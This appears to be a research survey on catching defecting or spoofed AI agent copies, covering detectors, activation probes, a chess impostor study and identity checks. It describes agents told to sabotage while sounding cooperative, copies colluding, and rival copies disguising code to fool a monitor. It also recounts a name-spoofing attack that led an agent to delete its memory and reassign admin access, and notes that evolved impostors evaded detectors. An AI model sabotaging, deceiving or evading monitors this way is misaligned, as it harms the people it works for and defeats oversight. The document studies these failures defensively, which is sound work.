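| Written reasoning | The text it writes for itself before acting | It plans to hide a mistake |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes while it runs | It has an aim that it never writes down |

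A teammate can usually see the first two and sometimes the next two. Only someone who runs the model or has the developer's cooperation can record its activations.

### A defector in the kitchen

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) compared three of these kinds of evidence in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini worked in one kitchen. One fetched onions, one fetched tomatoes, one sliced, and one cooked and served. They had 180 seconds and at most 250 actions to serve as many soups as they could, and they chatted while they worked.

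In most episodes, the researchers made Player 2, the tomato fetcher, a turned copy by giving it a hidden persona. It misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps but remained cooperative in the chat. Its teammates could not change its actions by talking to it, so they could recover only by reorganising their own work.

A teammate needed different evidence to notice each of the three personas. The "reneger" promised one thing and did another, which a teammate could notice by comparing Player 2's words with its next action. The "misallocator" did useful work but took over other players' jobs, so a teammate had to compare everyone's actions with their assignments. The "disruptor" made its teammates walk further by leaving half-finished ingredients on inconvenient tables, and a teammate had to follow the ingredients over many steps to notice this.

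The researchers ran 30 episodes for each combination of three kitchens, four conditions (the three personas and a team with no persona) and two monitoring prompts, 720 in total. The table shows results for the weaker prompt, averaged over the three kitchens.

| Persona | First sign of detection (action number) | Teammate named Player 2 | Same message also described the problem | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
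| None | | | | 7.4 |
| Reneger | 47 | 90% | 61% | 6.0 |
| Misallocator | 42 | 88% | 54% | 6.3 |
| Disruptor | 77 | 97% | 31% | 4.7 |

The disruptor did the most damage and took the longest to notice. This also held when Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In a small check with 15 episodes per position, they gave the disruptor persona to the slicer or the cook instead. Teammates needed 138 actions to notice the slicer and 118 to notice the cook, probably because they first blamed the players who supplied the ingredients.

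Even a naming rate of 97% is weak evidence that the teams recognised the culprit. Whenever the software registered a possible bottleneck, it prompted an agent to speak and address one specific player by name. The researchers coded the chat only in episodes with a defecting copy, so the false alarm rate, meaning how often teams would have blamed a cooperative Player 2, is unknown. The prinias' mobbing of cuckoo finches did not prove recognition either.

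A message that names Player 2 and describes the problem is more informative. For example, one teammate facing a reneger told Player 2 that the tomatoes were already in the pot and went off to serve. Teammates facing a disruptor mostly repeated requests, and in 64 of 90 episodes they made the same request at least twice without adding any information. They could see that tomato slices were missing, but not that Player 2 had put them in the wrong place several steps earlier.

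Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when one message both names the culprit and describes what is wrong. Teams with a reneger clearly sped up after detecting it, while teams with a disruptor did not measurably recover. But the personas differ in other ways that could explain the difference in recovery. For each persona, episodes with such a message averaged only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups than all episodes in which a teammate named Player 2.

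The stronger monitoring prompt told the agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and to tell that player what to do.

| Persona | Soups with weaker prompt | Soups with stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams without a defecting copy lost 37.5% of their output. They blamed teammates for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. The prompt seems to have lowered the agents' threshold for accusing a teammate without making them much better at telling a defector from a cooperative one.

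The loss is better established than the benefit. This comparison uses 30 pairs of episodes per persona, and its averages for the weaker prompt differ from those in the larger set of 90 episodes. In the larger set, teams with a disruptor made 4.7 soups with the weaker prompt, almost the same as the 4.8 they made with the stronger one. Teams without a defector made 7.4, so a fall to 5.0 would still be a loss of about a third.

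Even if the full benefit is real, it would rarely justify the loss. If the company divided its 10,000 copies into 2,500 teams of four, the stronger prompt would gain 2.1 soups in the one team with a disruptor and lose three in each of the other 2,499. To break even, about 59% of teams would need a disruptor. That share would be lower for a defecting copy that leaks customer data, which does far more harm than a few lost soups, but the company would still lose work to false alarms in every team.

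### Detectors that read messages

A separate program can watch the agents without interrupting their work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested one that reads only what agents write in *Who's the Mole?*. They built teams of GPT-4o mini copies and gave one copy in each team hidden instructions to sabotage the work while sounding helpful. That copy followed one of four strategies: arguing for a plausible but inferior answer, steering the discussion towards a different question, presenting invented facts as common knowledge, or dragging out the discussion with needless detail.

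All four can do harm, though of different kinds. In teams without a leader, invented facts reduced accuracy on a programming test from 84% to 55%. Needless detail barely changed accuracy on general-knowledge questions, but it made the team process 68% more text, which the company would have to pay for.

The detector, AgentXposed, has a language model score each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including one concerning honesty, and repeat the scoring as the discussion continues. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, the detector questions it in a style adapted from a police interrogation technique. AgentXposed caught 74% to 78% of the copies that argued for inferior answers, depending on how the team was organised, but only 56% to 64% of those that caused delays. It caught up to 95% of copies that made no effort to hide their intentions.

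At least three quarters of the method's flags were correct, but every team had a malicious member. With one impostor among 10,000 copies, nearly all the flags would be false. The method also measures change from an agent's own early behaviour, so it may be less suited to detecting a copy that has been malicious from the start.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) directly reports the false alarm rate of a prototype that reads the messages agents post in a shared conversation. Gosmar and Dahl tested it on 500 synthetic attacks, such as attempts to steal data or impersonate another agent, and 500 harmless messages, many of which they had designed to look suspicious.

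| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four keyword rules | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 84% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 2% |

The keyword rules caught 130 of the 180 easiest attacks and none of the harder ones. Gemma, a small language model from Google, caught all the easy attacks and 93 of the 135 hardest. Qwen, from Alibaba, did much worse, mostly because its threshold was higher. In the bell-curve model, Gemma's results correspond to a d' of about 2.2 and Qwen's to about 1.8. When Gosmar and Dahl lowered Qwen's threshold, its hit rate on the half of the messages set aside for testing rose from 40% to 69%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%.

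For a rare impostor, Qwen's original threshold would be the better choice. Suppose the company judges each of its 10,000 copies on one message, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The expected loss would then be equivalent to about 790 false alarms with Qwen, 1,000 with no detector, and about 1,300 with Gemma. Gemma would catch the impostor more often but also flag about 1,140 cooperative copies. The company would choose the wrong detector if it used measures that weight hits and false alarms as if half of all messages were attacks.

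Some patterns only show up across several messages, so the prototype also checks for bursts, repeated questions and unusual message lengths. Gosmar and Dahl ran this check on 100 longer conversations. It flagged 40 of the 50 malicious conversations, but also 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every one in which an agent had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The check ignores what a message is about, so it can't distinguish an agent probing for secrets from one that needs an answer.

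### Tracing harm to its source

An agent that sends a harmful message may only be repeating what another agent told it. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a team as a graph. Each point is one agent in one round of work, and the links show who read whose messages and connect each agent's points from one round to the next.

The detector PropGuard first scores every point using only the agent's response and selects the three most suspicious. Starting from those three, a small language model explores neighbouring points, reading the messages, stored memories and tool results that each agent had received. A second model then decides which points are harmful. PropGuard treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as the sources, repairs them, and reruns the later work that depended on them.

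In one example, an attacker had poisoned the memories of several agents, and all three initial suspects were honest agents that the poisoned ones had influenced. PropGuard traced this influence back to every poisoned agent but also wrongly flagged one innocent agent. A detector that judged each agent by its own response would have flagged the three honest agents.

Yan and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on four team structures. Without a defence, the attacks compromised 23% to 56% of agents, depending on the attack and team structure. With PropGuard, they compromised 5% to 21%. In teams with randomly chosen links, attacks through tools compromised 7% of agents when PropGuard used all its evidence and 23% when it used only the agents' responses.

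They also tested AgentXposed, set to remove any agent it identified as malicious. In eight of the 20 combinations, attacks compromised more agents with AgentXposed than with no defence. These attacks differ from the ones AgentXposed's designers used, which suggests that a detector's results on one kind of defection may not carry over to another.

PropGuard's results do not show how well it would find a rare defector. In one published example, three of eight agents were attackers, and the main results measure how far attacks spread rather than how many innocent agents PropGuard flagged. A lone copy that quietly sends data to an outsider would also leave no trail through its teammates for PropGuard to follow.

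### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company that stores this text can search it for signs of defection. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, mentions one earlier test of detectors that read openly deceptive reasoning. Such a detector would miss a copy that never writes down its aim. The paper also cites evidence that the accuracy of deception detectors varies with the setting and the type of lie, so it treats false statements, concealment and evasive answers as separate targets.

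### Reading a copy's internal state

Activations may reveal an aim that an agent never expresses. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, record the activations in the last layer of the model at the end of each response. They average these over many normal responses to obtain a typical pattern, then measure how far each new response departs from it:

departure = 1 − cosine similarity with the typical pattern

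The cosine similarity is 1 if two patterns point in the same direction, so a perfectly typical response has a departure of 0. The detector, AcMAS, flags an agent when the departure exceeds a threshold. Identical copies make this easier because they can all be compared with one typical pattern, while a mixed deployment needs one for each model.

AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.94 when agents took turns, and detectors based on communication graphs scored 0.72. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. When agents worked at their own pace, AcMAS scored 0.93, but the graph-based detectors fell to 0.38 because they rely on agents working in rounds. The tests covered teams of 8 to 80 agents, with attacks on up to 40% of them. F1 depends on how common malicious agents are, so it would be far lower if only one agent in 10,000 were malicious.

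It is also unclear what such a detector responds to. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that earlier tests compared agents instructed to collude with agents given no such instruction, so a detector could score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent intended to follow it. They therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused.

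In their main test, committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. Some agents were secretly instructed to push the option the evidence did not support. The researchers' own version of AcMAS flagged 88% of the agents that colluded, but also 85% of those that refused to. Colluders were thus only 1.04 times as likely to be flagged as refusers, so a flag is almost useless for telling them apart.

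A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, seemed to do better at first, but it relied mainly on the instruction in the agents' context. Mohsin and Rahman measured the chance that it would score a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen refuser, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their best probe reached 1.00 after they included refusers in its training, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction.

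The agents' activations still carried some information about the decision to collude, and they revealed attempts that the conversation did not. The researchers gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to collude, and trained another probe on these choices. The probe scored 0.73 without the instruction. As a monitor, it caught 45% of collusion attempts with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught only 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote.

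A detector that recognises when a copy has read a malicious instruction can be useful even if it can't tell whether the copy obeyed. If a web page contains an instruction to steal data, the company would want to know which copies have read it, including those that refused. But if 1,000 copies read the page and one obeys, flagging all 1,000 does not identify the defector.

A copy with altered weights may have no malicious instruction to find. Mohsin and Rahman tested this case by training the collusive goal into some agents' weights. Probes trained only on agents with instructions still separated the altered agents from honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. The probes may have detected some other trace of the additional training rather than the goal, but either would help a company looking for tampering.

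Agents can also deceive without being instructed to or having their weights altered. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that activations predicted whether an agent would deceive before it took the decisive step. Pushing the activations in the honest direction turned 56% of selected deceptive runs into honest ones, which suggests that the signal influences the behaviour. AgentDecept warns against treating a probe's score as a direct reading of what a model believes. Mohsin and Rahman also found that a threshold set for a given false alarm rate no longer held that rate after the prompts were reworded.

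### Harm that resembles ordinary work

Slow sabotage was the hardest kind of defection to detect both in the kitchen and in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, even though the detectors were quite different. Every cooperative copy sometimes takes a detour or raises an unnecessary concern, so no single act reveals the defector.

The log may still contain evidence that teammates miss. By a simple rule based on walking distances, a cooperative Player 2 in the kitchen left ingredients in an inconvenient place in 2.1% of relevant steps, and a disruptor did so in 29.6%. If the steps are independent, a program that counted these placements would need about 17 relevant steps, on average, to reach even odds that a copy was the one disruptor among 10,000. The teammates had access to the same actions, but in most episodes they never described the problem.

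However, someone has to tell that program to count detours. Detection is also easier because the disruptor takes so many of them. If a defecting copy only doubled the ordinary rate, from 2.1% to 4.2%, the program would need about 1,100 relevant steps to detect it. A cooperative copy with a harder assignment could easily show the same increase.

Detectors also have difficulty with harm that is spread across several copies. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several instances got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. Gosmar and Dahl did not test their prototype on collusion. A company that checked its 10,000 copies in pairs would have about 50 million pairs to judge. Even with a false alarm rate of one in a million, it would flag about 50 innocent pairs and still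 miss an attack that is visible only when three copies are considered together.

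## Should the agents watch one another, or should an outside detector do it?

A company can tell its agents to look out for impostors among their teammates, or it can give that job to a separate program that only reads their messages. The most direct comparison is *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), a Ghent University study in which teams of four AI agents played chess, sometimes with an impostor on the team. The results favour the outside detector, though less firmly than the headline scores suggest. A deployment of 10,000 copies also differs from a chess team in ways that matter for both options.

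### A chess team with one impostor

Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against the program Stockfish, which was set to play like a national-level player. On each of the team's turns, Stockfish supplied up to four candidate moves, ranging from the best to a poor one. The agents were not told which was which. Each agent analysed one candidate, read the other analyses, recommended a move and voted. The agents had no memory of earlier turns. A game lasted up to 20 team turns, and the researchers ran 14 conditions of 20 games each, using the same 20 openings in every condition.

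They scored each game by Stockfish's evaluation of the final position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +100 means the team is ahead by about one pawn, and +300 by about a bishop or knight. On a chess expert's advice, they treated differences below 100 as too small to matter.

The impostor was a copy with hidden instructions. It privately worked out how good its move was, then misled the team about it and argued for a weak move. It avoided arguing for the worst move because that would have been hard to defend. Early impostors used strategies from the start of an automated search, and evolved impostors used later ones that had done more damage and were better at evading detectors. The table gives each team's median score. The fourteenth condition, an agent playing alone, scored 0.

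| Team | No defence | Warned of a possible impostor | Shown an outside detector's scores | Warned and shown scores | Detector silently expels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 | +93 | +33 | |
| One agent weak but honest | +91 | +64 | | | |
| One early impostor | −116 | +72 | | | |
| One evolved impostor | −284.5 | +145 | +30.5 | +31.5 | +262 |

Four honest agents did better than one, but a single impostor more than cancelled the benefit. Deception did more harm than incompetence. The team lost 107 centipawns when a much weaker chess player replaced one agent, and 314 when an early impostor did.

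### What a warning does to honest agents

When all four agents were honest, warning them that one might be an impostor lowered the median from +198 to +46.5. The agents tended to treat a possible impostor as a certain one. In one game, several of them accused different teammates on the same move. In another, an agent noticed errors in its own analysis and concluded that it "must have been the imposter". When the team included the weak player, the other three once agreed that its mistakes were deliberate. Warned agents also produced 57% more reasoning per turn, much of it about whom to trust. Because all members can read the team's discussion, a real impostor could see every accusation and learn what had given it away.

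Warned teams clearly reason more, but it is less certain that they play worse chess. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude in an appendix that awareness changes the teams' deliberation but not their chess. Warned teams chose the best move about as often as unwarned ones (67% and 65% of the time), although they made serious errors in 2.0% of decisions, compared with 0.8% for unwarned teams. The two conditions differ statistically significantly only in a joint test that includes the amount of reasoning.

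Twenty games is also a small sample for results that vary this much, so a gap of 100 centipawns between two conditions may be mostly luck. Honest agents had a median of +198 without the outside detector's scores and +93 with them, but the detector's scores can't explain most of the team's blunders. In the two impostor-free conditions with such scores, the team chose one of the worst available moves 17 times, and in 16 of those cases most agents had already settled on the move before they saw any scores.

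With an evolved impostor on the team, the same warning raised the median from −284.5 to +145 centipawns, perhaps because the agents now had a real impostor to suspect. However, impostors in unwarned teams could start from any of the candidate moves, while those in warned teams always started from one of the better two and had to argue against it. Warned teams also adopted the impostor's bad suggestions almost as often as unwarned teams did (17.5% vs. 19.7%). Some of the 430-centipawn improvement therefore probably has causes other than the agents' suspicion.

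Taken at face value, these results imply that a warning helps overall only if enough teams contain an impostor. The threshold can be calculated from averages, which, unlike medians, can be combined across teams. The warning lowered the average for honest teams by about 112 centipawns (from +271 to +159) and raised it for teams with an evolved impostor by about 305 (from −59 to +246). It therefore helps overall when more than 112 / (112 + 305), or about 27%, of teams contain an evolved impostor. For early impostors, the threshold is about 31%.

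If the company divides its 10,000 copies into 2,500 teams of four and one copy is an impostor, only 0.04% of teams contain one. Warning everybody would do about 900 times as much harm to the honest teams as good to the infiltrated one. As in the kitchen experiment by Heo and colleagues, only an impostor that could do far more damage would justify the warning.

### Informing the team or acting for it

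The outside detector in the chess study was a small language model with 3 billion parameters. For each agent, it read the initial analyses and that agent's recommendation, estimated the probability that the agent was the impostor, and flagged the agent if that probability exceeded 50%. Against evolved impostors, it flagged the impostor in 34% of turns and almost never flagged another agent.

The researchers first showed these probabilities to the agents before the vote. This helped when the detector noticed the impostor. Teams adopted 4% of the bad suggestions from a flagged impostor and 20% of those from an unflagged one. But when all the scores were zero, agents often misread them. In 28% of the reasoning summaries that discussed the scores in honest, unwarned teams, the agent took them as reassurance, as intended. In another 29%, the agent took them as proof that its teammates were good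 at chess, in 15% as ratings of the moves, and in 10% as evidence of guilt. In 13% of such summaries from warned teams, the agent reasoned that it must be the impostor itself because everyone else had been cleared.

The most worrying reading is the one in which honesty was confused with competence. When one agent favoured the best move and the majority favoured another, that agent gave in to the majority in 8 of 26 cases without the scores and in 22 of 26 with them. The accompanying instructions told agents to prefer moves supported by teammates the detector rated as trustworthy, which amounts to following the majority if it rates everyone that way. Yet removing this advice did not help teams with an evolved impostor; their median was then +0.5.

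In the last condition, the detector gave the agents no information and expelled any agent it flagged for the rest of the game. It removed the impostor in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, and expelled only one honest agent in the whole series. The median was +262, about as good as an honest team's. The detector can do this despite flagging an impostor only 34% of the time, because one flag is enough to expel it. If the flags were independent, the first would have come after about three decisions rather than seven. Some strategies evidently evaded detection repeatedly, so checking the same agent again provided less new evidence than the 34% rate suggests.

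The comparison with the other conditions is flawed because the same agent was the impostor throughout the expulsion games, while in most other games software picked a new impostor every turn. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test a permanent impostor in an undefended team, but they did test one in a team whose agents saw each teammate's highest score so far. That team's median score was only +46.5. Its mean was +158, compared with +221 for the expulsion team, a much smaller gap than the one between their medians. When the impostor changed every turn and the detector silently discarded a flagged agent's contribution for that turn only, the median was −171.5.

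A permanent impostor is like a single defecting copy. When the impostor role passes to a different agent every turn, it is more like a tendency that all the copies share, which a company cannot remove by expelling agents.

### Detectors and impostors that adapt

Copies can watch each other only if the model they share can recognise deception. Le Mercier and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro complete records of the team's discussions and asked it to find the impostors. It caught 52 of 132, and 22 of its 74 flags were wrong. It tended to treat agents that argued reasonably for a decent move as honest. The honest agents it wrongly flagged had often changed their minds after reading their teammates' analyses.

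They summarised such results with F1. Its formula, with precision as the share of flags that are correct, is

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Gemini had a precision of 0.70 and a hit rate of 0.39, for an F1 of 0.51. It can catch a larger share of impostors, though. In a later test that asked about one agent at a time, it caught 87% of them without seeing any examples, but it also flagged 11% of honest agents.

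A much simpler program that counted words and pairs of neighbouring words looked better at first. Its F1 was 0.99 on strategies similar to those it had trained on. Software then continued the search for better impostors by varying their tone and style of argument, keeping the combinations that worked, and avoiding wording that had exposed earlier versions. Against the resulting strategies, the word-counting program's F1 fell to 0.02. Giving it the initial analyses as well raised its F1 to only about 0.41, while the small language model reached 0.62.

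Since new strategies will keep appearing, the researchers also trained their detector to adjust quickly. Most of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, and a small final part, the head, turns those numbers into a verdict. The training program repeatedly took one strategy, adjusted the head using 20 labelled examples, ten from impostors and ten from honest agents, and then changed the rest of the model so that such adjustments would work better. When a new strategy appears, only the head has to change, which takes seconds. Adjusting the head raised the average F1 across 62 new strategies from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with a rise from 0.54 to 0.56 for an otherwise similar detector with ordinary training.

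Those figures come from tests with one impostor for every five honest agents. With one for every 75, the adjustment raised the hit rate from 48% to 69% but cut precision from 82% to 36%. Half of the 20 examples came from impostors, so the adjusted head's threshold was suited to a setting where impostors are common. The threshold needs to be reset for the real base rate, but the standard correction overshot when the researchers tried it, raising precision to 75% and lowering the hit rate to 30%. They recommend setting the threshold on ordinary honest messages, which are plentiful in any deployment.

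Ten examples of a new kind of impostor are harder to collect. A detector that flags a third of an impostor's turns would collect ten within three or four games, but a detector that never flags the new strategy would collect none, and the company would first learn of the strategy from the harm it caused. If only one of 10,000 copies is an impostor, that copy may also be the only source of examples.

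### Why one level of suspicion is not enough

The dissenters who gave in to the majority were right about the move, but a suspicious team might have ignored them even if they had held firm. Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 separate the error of giving in from the error of ignoring a correct dissenter.

In the first, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. It could discover this only by noticing that the scout's reports contradicted the others. As that rate rose, Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the company's Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

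In the second experiment, no agent lied. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and the facts that only individual agents knew favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of other models chose correctly in only 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

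Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and people find it difficult too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes tasks in which leaving out any one private fact hides the correct answer. On such a task, wrongly silencing one honest copy is enough to make the team fail.

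A liar and an honest agent with decisive private knowledge look similar to their teammates, because each contradicts what the others believe. An agent that discounts every lone dissenter is safer from the liar but will miss the decisive fact, and an agent that takes every dissenter seriously has the opposite problem. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more sceptical or more trusting can fix one failure only by making the other worse. In signal detection theory, this adjustment moves the threshold. To reduce both errors, agents need a larger d', which means better evidence about which dissenters to believe.

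### What teammates can do better

A teammate's track record is one source of such evidence. The chess agents had no memory of past turns, and in most conditions the impostor changed every turn, so they could not use track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models five earlier rounds of answers from two peers, in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, then a new question with both peers' answers.

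Small models with ordinary training made little use of their peers' track records. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question, so that the previously reliable one was wrong, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It would have fallen much further if the model had followed the peer with the better record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy was 48.7%, worse than the 64.9% it achieved alone. Dividing the job into two steps helped. The model first read only the history and wrote a profile of each peer, then answered the question using the profiles. On programming problems where peers gave only their answers, this raised the same model's accuracy from 50% to 76% without further training.

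Records are less useful against a copy that starts defecting partway through its work, because its record is still excellent then, just as the reliable peer's was after the swap. Teammates that had learned to trust records would be the most likely to follow it.

Mutual watching has also done well in teams that contained a bad agent. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one error-prone agent into teams running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They told the agents to challenge one another's messages and added an inspector to correct those messages. In two of the most vulnerable teams, the two defences together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. However, the faulty agents did not adapt to the defences, and every test of the defences included a fault. Warnings also helped at chess when there was a fault to find.

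The way the team was organised mattered even without these defences. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compared several versions of the work, by 10.5% in teams of equals, and by 23.7% when each agent passed its work to the next. A company can therefore gain some protection by having two agents do the same task and a third compare the results, even if none of them is told to look for a defector.

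The strongest reason to involve teammates is that they have information an outsider lacks. A copy that runs a colleague's code finds out whether it works, while a detector that only reads messages can only go by how honest the colleague sounds. Likewise, the agent with four scouts could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped and could be checked against each other.

Spreading detection among many agents also avoids a single point of failure. An attacker who can fool or break into a central detector can get past it in every team at once. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes reputation systems in which agents record how their dealings with others turned out and collectively avoid those that behave badly, with no central authority. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own watchdog, which rates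 the teammates it deals with and collects reports about them from other agents. The watchdog lowers its trust in an agent whose report differs too much from its own current estimate. This protects against false accusations, but it also penalises the first agent to report honestly that a trusted teammate has defected.

Having many watchers also helps less when they are copies of one model. If three teammates each missed 61% of impostors independently, only 23% would get past all three. Identical copies share blind spots, so the real figure could be close to 61%.

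These strengths and weaknesses suggest dividing the work. Teammates could report facts to a detector outside the team, such as a test that failed or a file that changed unexpectedly. The detector would then decide whether anything was wrong and act without announcing it. The agents wouldn't have to judge each other's motives, and the detector would have more evidence than messages alone. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, so it's unclear whether agents would report reliably without becoming suspicious of each other.

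### From one in four to one in 10,000

The impostor made up a quarter of every chess team that had one. At that base rate, a detector can raise many false alarms and still be right most of the time. Le Mercier and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 6% to 13% of honest agents when prompted with a few labelled examples (their detailed results range from 6.4% to 11.1%, including a version with no examples). At the reported rates, each check of 10,000 copies with one impostor among them would raise 600 to 1,300 false alarms.

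The table applies the detailed results to such a deployment. The last row uses the small trained detector's hit rate against evolved impostors and its false alarm rate in games without an impostor, both from live games.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags in the chess study | False alarms per check of 10,000 copies | Chance that a flagged copy is the impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
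| Gemini, no examples | 87% | 11.1% | 72% | 1,110 | 1 in 1,280 |
| Gemini, 5 examples | 99.6% | 7.8% | 81% | 780 | 1 in 780 |
| Gemini, 10 examples | 99.6% | 6.4% | 84% | 640 | 1 in 640 |
| Small trained detector | 34% | 0.03% | 99% | 3 | 1 in 10 |

When given ten examples, Gemini almost never misses an impostor. In the study, 84% of its flags were right, but in the large deployment fewer than 0.2% would be. It would also cost about $290 per check at the study's prices, while the small detector runs on the company's own hardware.

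The small detector is far better suited to finding a rare impostor, but its advantage depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from just one false alarm in 3,184 judgements of honest agents in impostor-free games. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%, which would mean 17 false alarms per check of 10,000 agents rather than three. Both figures also come from chess discussions among four copies of one model, and cooperative copies doing varied office work may well look suspicious more often.

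Silent expulsion is also riskier at this scale. At one false alarm in 3,184 judgements, an honest agent would be expelled in about 2.5% of 20-turn chess games. But 2,500 teams working for 20 turns would lose about 63 honest copies in the search for one impostor. The chess teams could spare a member because the remaining three played almost as well, but a company may also lose the expelled copy's unfinished work.

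The company could instead wait for a second flag before expelling a copy. If false alarms were independent, the expected number of honest copies expelled over 20 turns would fall from 63 to about 0.2, and the company would still catch most impostors, though later. In practice, it would probably expel more honest copies than that, because one with an odd assignment may be flagged repeatedly.

An impostor may also be nearly as persuasive in a larger team of identical copies, even though its vote would count for less. The three honest chess agents seldom split over the impostor's suggestion. In 69% of the impostor's turns, none of them voted for it, in 25% all three did, and in 6% one or two did. If the impostor convinced one copy, it usually convinced the others. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test larger teams or teams with several impostors.

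## How can a spoofed agent be told from a genuine copy?

The impostors in the chess study were genuine copies with hidden instructions, so a detector could judge them only by what they wrote. A spoofed agent is an outsider, so the company can test each part of its claim to be a copy: that it controls a company-issued identity, that someone with authority assigned its job, that it runs the company's software, and that the company's model wrote its messages. Each part needs its own check, and an outsider that fails one may pass another.

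### Control of an identity

Most identity systems rely on two numbers, a private key that the agent keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The company creates a pair for each new copy and records the public key. To check the copy later, the detector sends it a random number. The copy combines this number with its private key to produce a signature, and the detector uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from the holder of the private key. An outsider that recorded an earlier exchange can't reuse it, because the detector sends a new number each time. The check takes well under a millisecond, and with a sound signature scheme, forgeries and false alarms are too rare to matter.

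Without an identity check, a detector has to judge an agent by appearances. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat access. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. When instructed, it deleted its memory files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

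In this case an agent had to detect a human impostor, but a spoofed agent could use the same trick. Discord's user IDs never change, so the agent could have caught the impostor in the second channel too if its standing instructions had included the owner's real ID. Shapira and colleagues recommend including it, but note that this works only on platforms with permanent IDs. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the study shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

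A false name can also fool a program. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first didn't know about one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work. One copy planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's automatic monitor would leave it running. Some also disguised harmful code as another agent's.

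The monitor in that plan relied on a name that any program could give. If it had required a signature, the disguised program would have needed the rival's private key. But the copies had administrator rights on their shared machine, so they could probably have read a key stored there as an ordinary file. Separate hardware that signs on request and never reveals its keys is safer, though an intruder that controls the machine may still be able to request signatures.

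A signature shows that the signer has the key, but the signer may not be the agent the company gave it to. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports attacks in which AI tools searched GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in. The attackers' agents then acted as those applications inside the victims' systems. These secrets work more like passwords than signing keys, but a leaked private key would be just as useful to a thief.

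The damage from a leak depends on how many copies share the key. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking its key in a given year. If each copy has its own key, the company should expect about one exposed identity a year. If they all share one key, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy leaks it, which would expose all 10,000 identities.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages the identities of AI agents, has a similar weak point. Companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the login credentials, while each agent identity holds its own permissions, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). An attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore access every agent identity made from it, according to Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026). Datadog demonstrated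 this by compromising a privileged agent through a blueprint that belonged to another organisation.

### Authority to act

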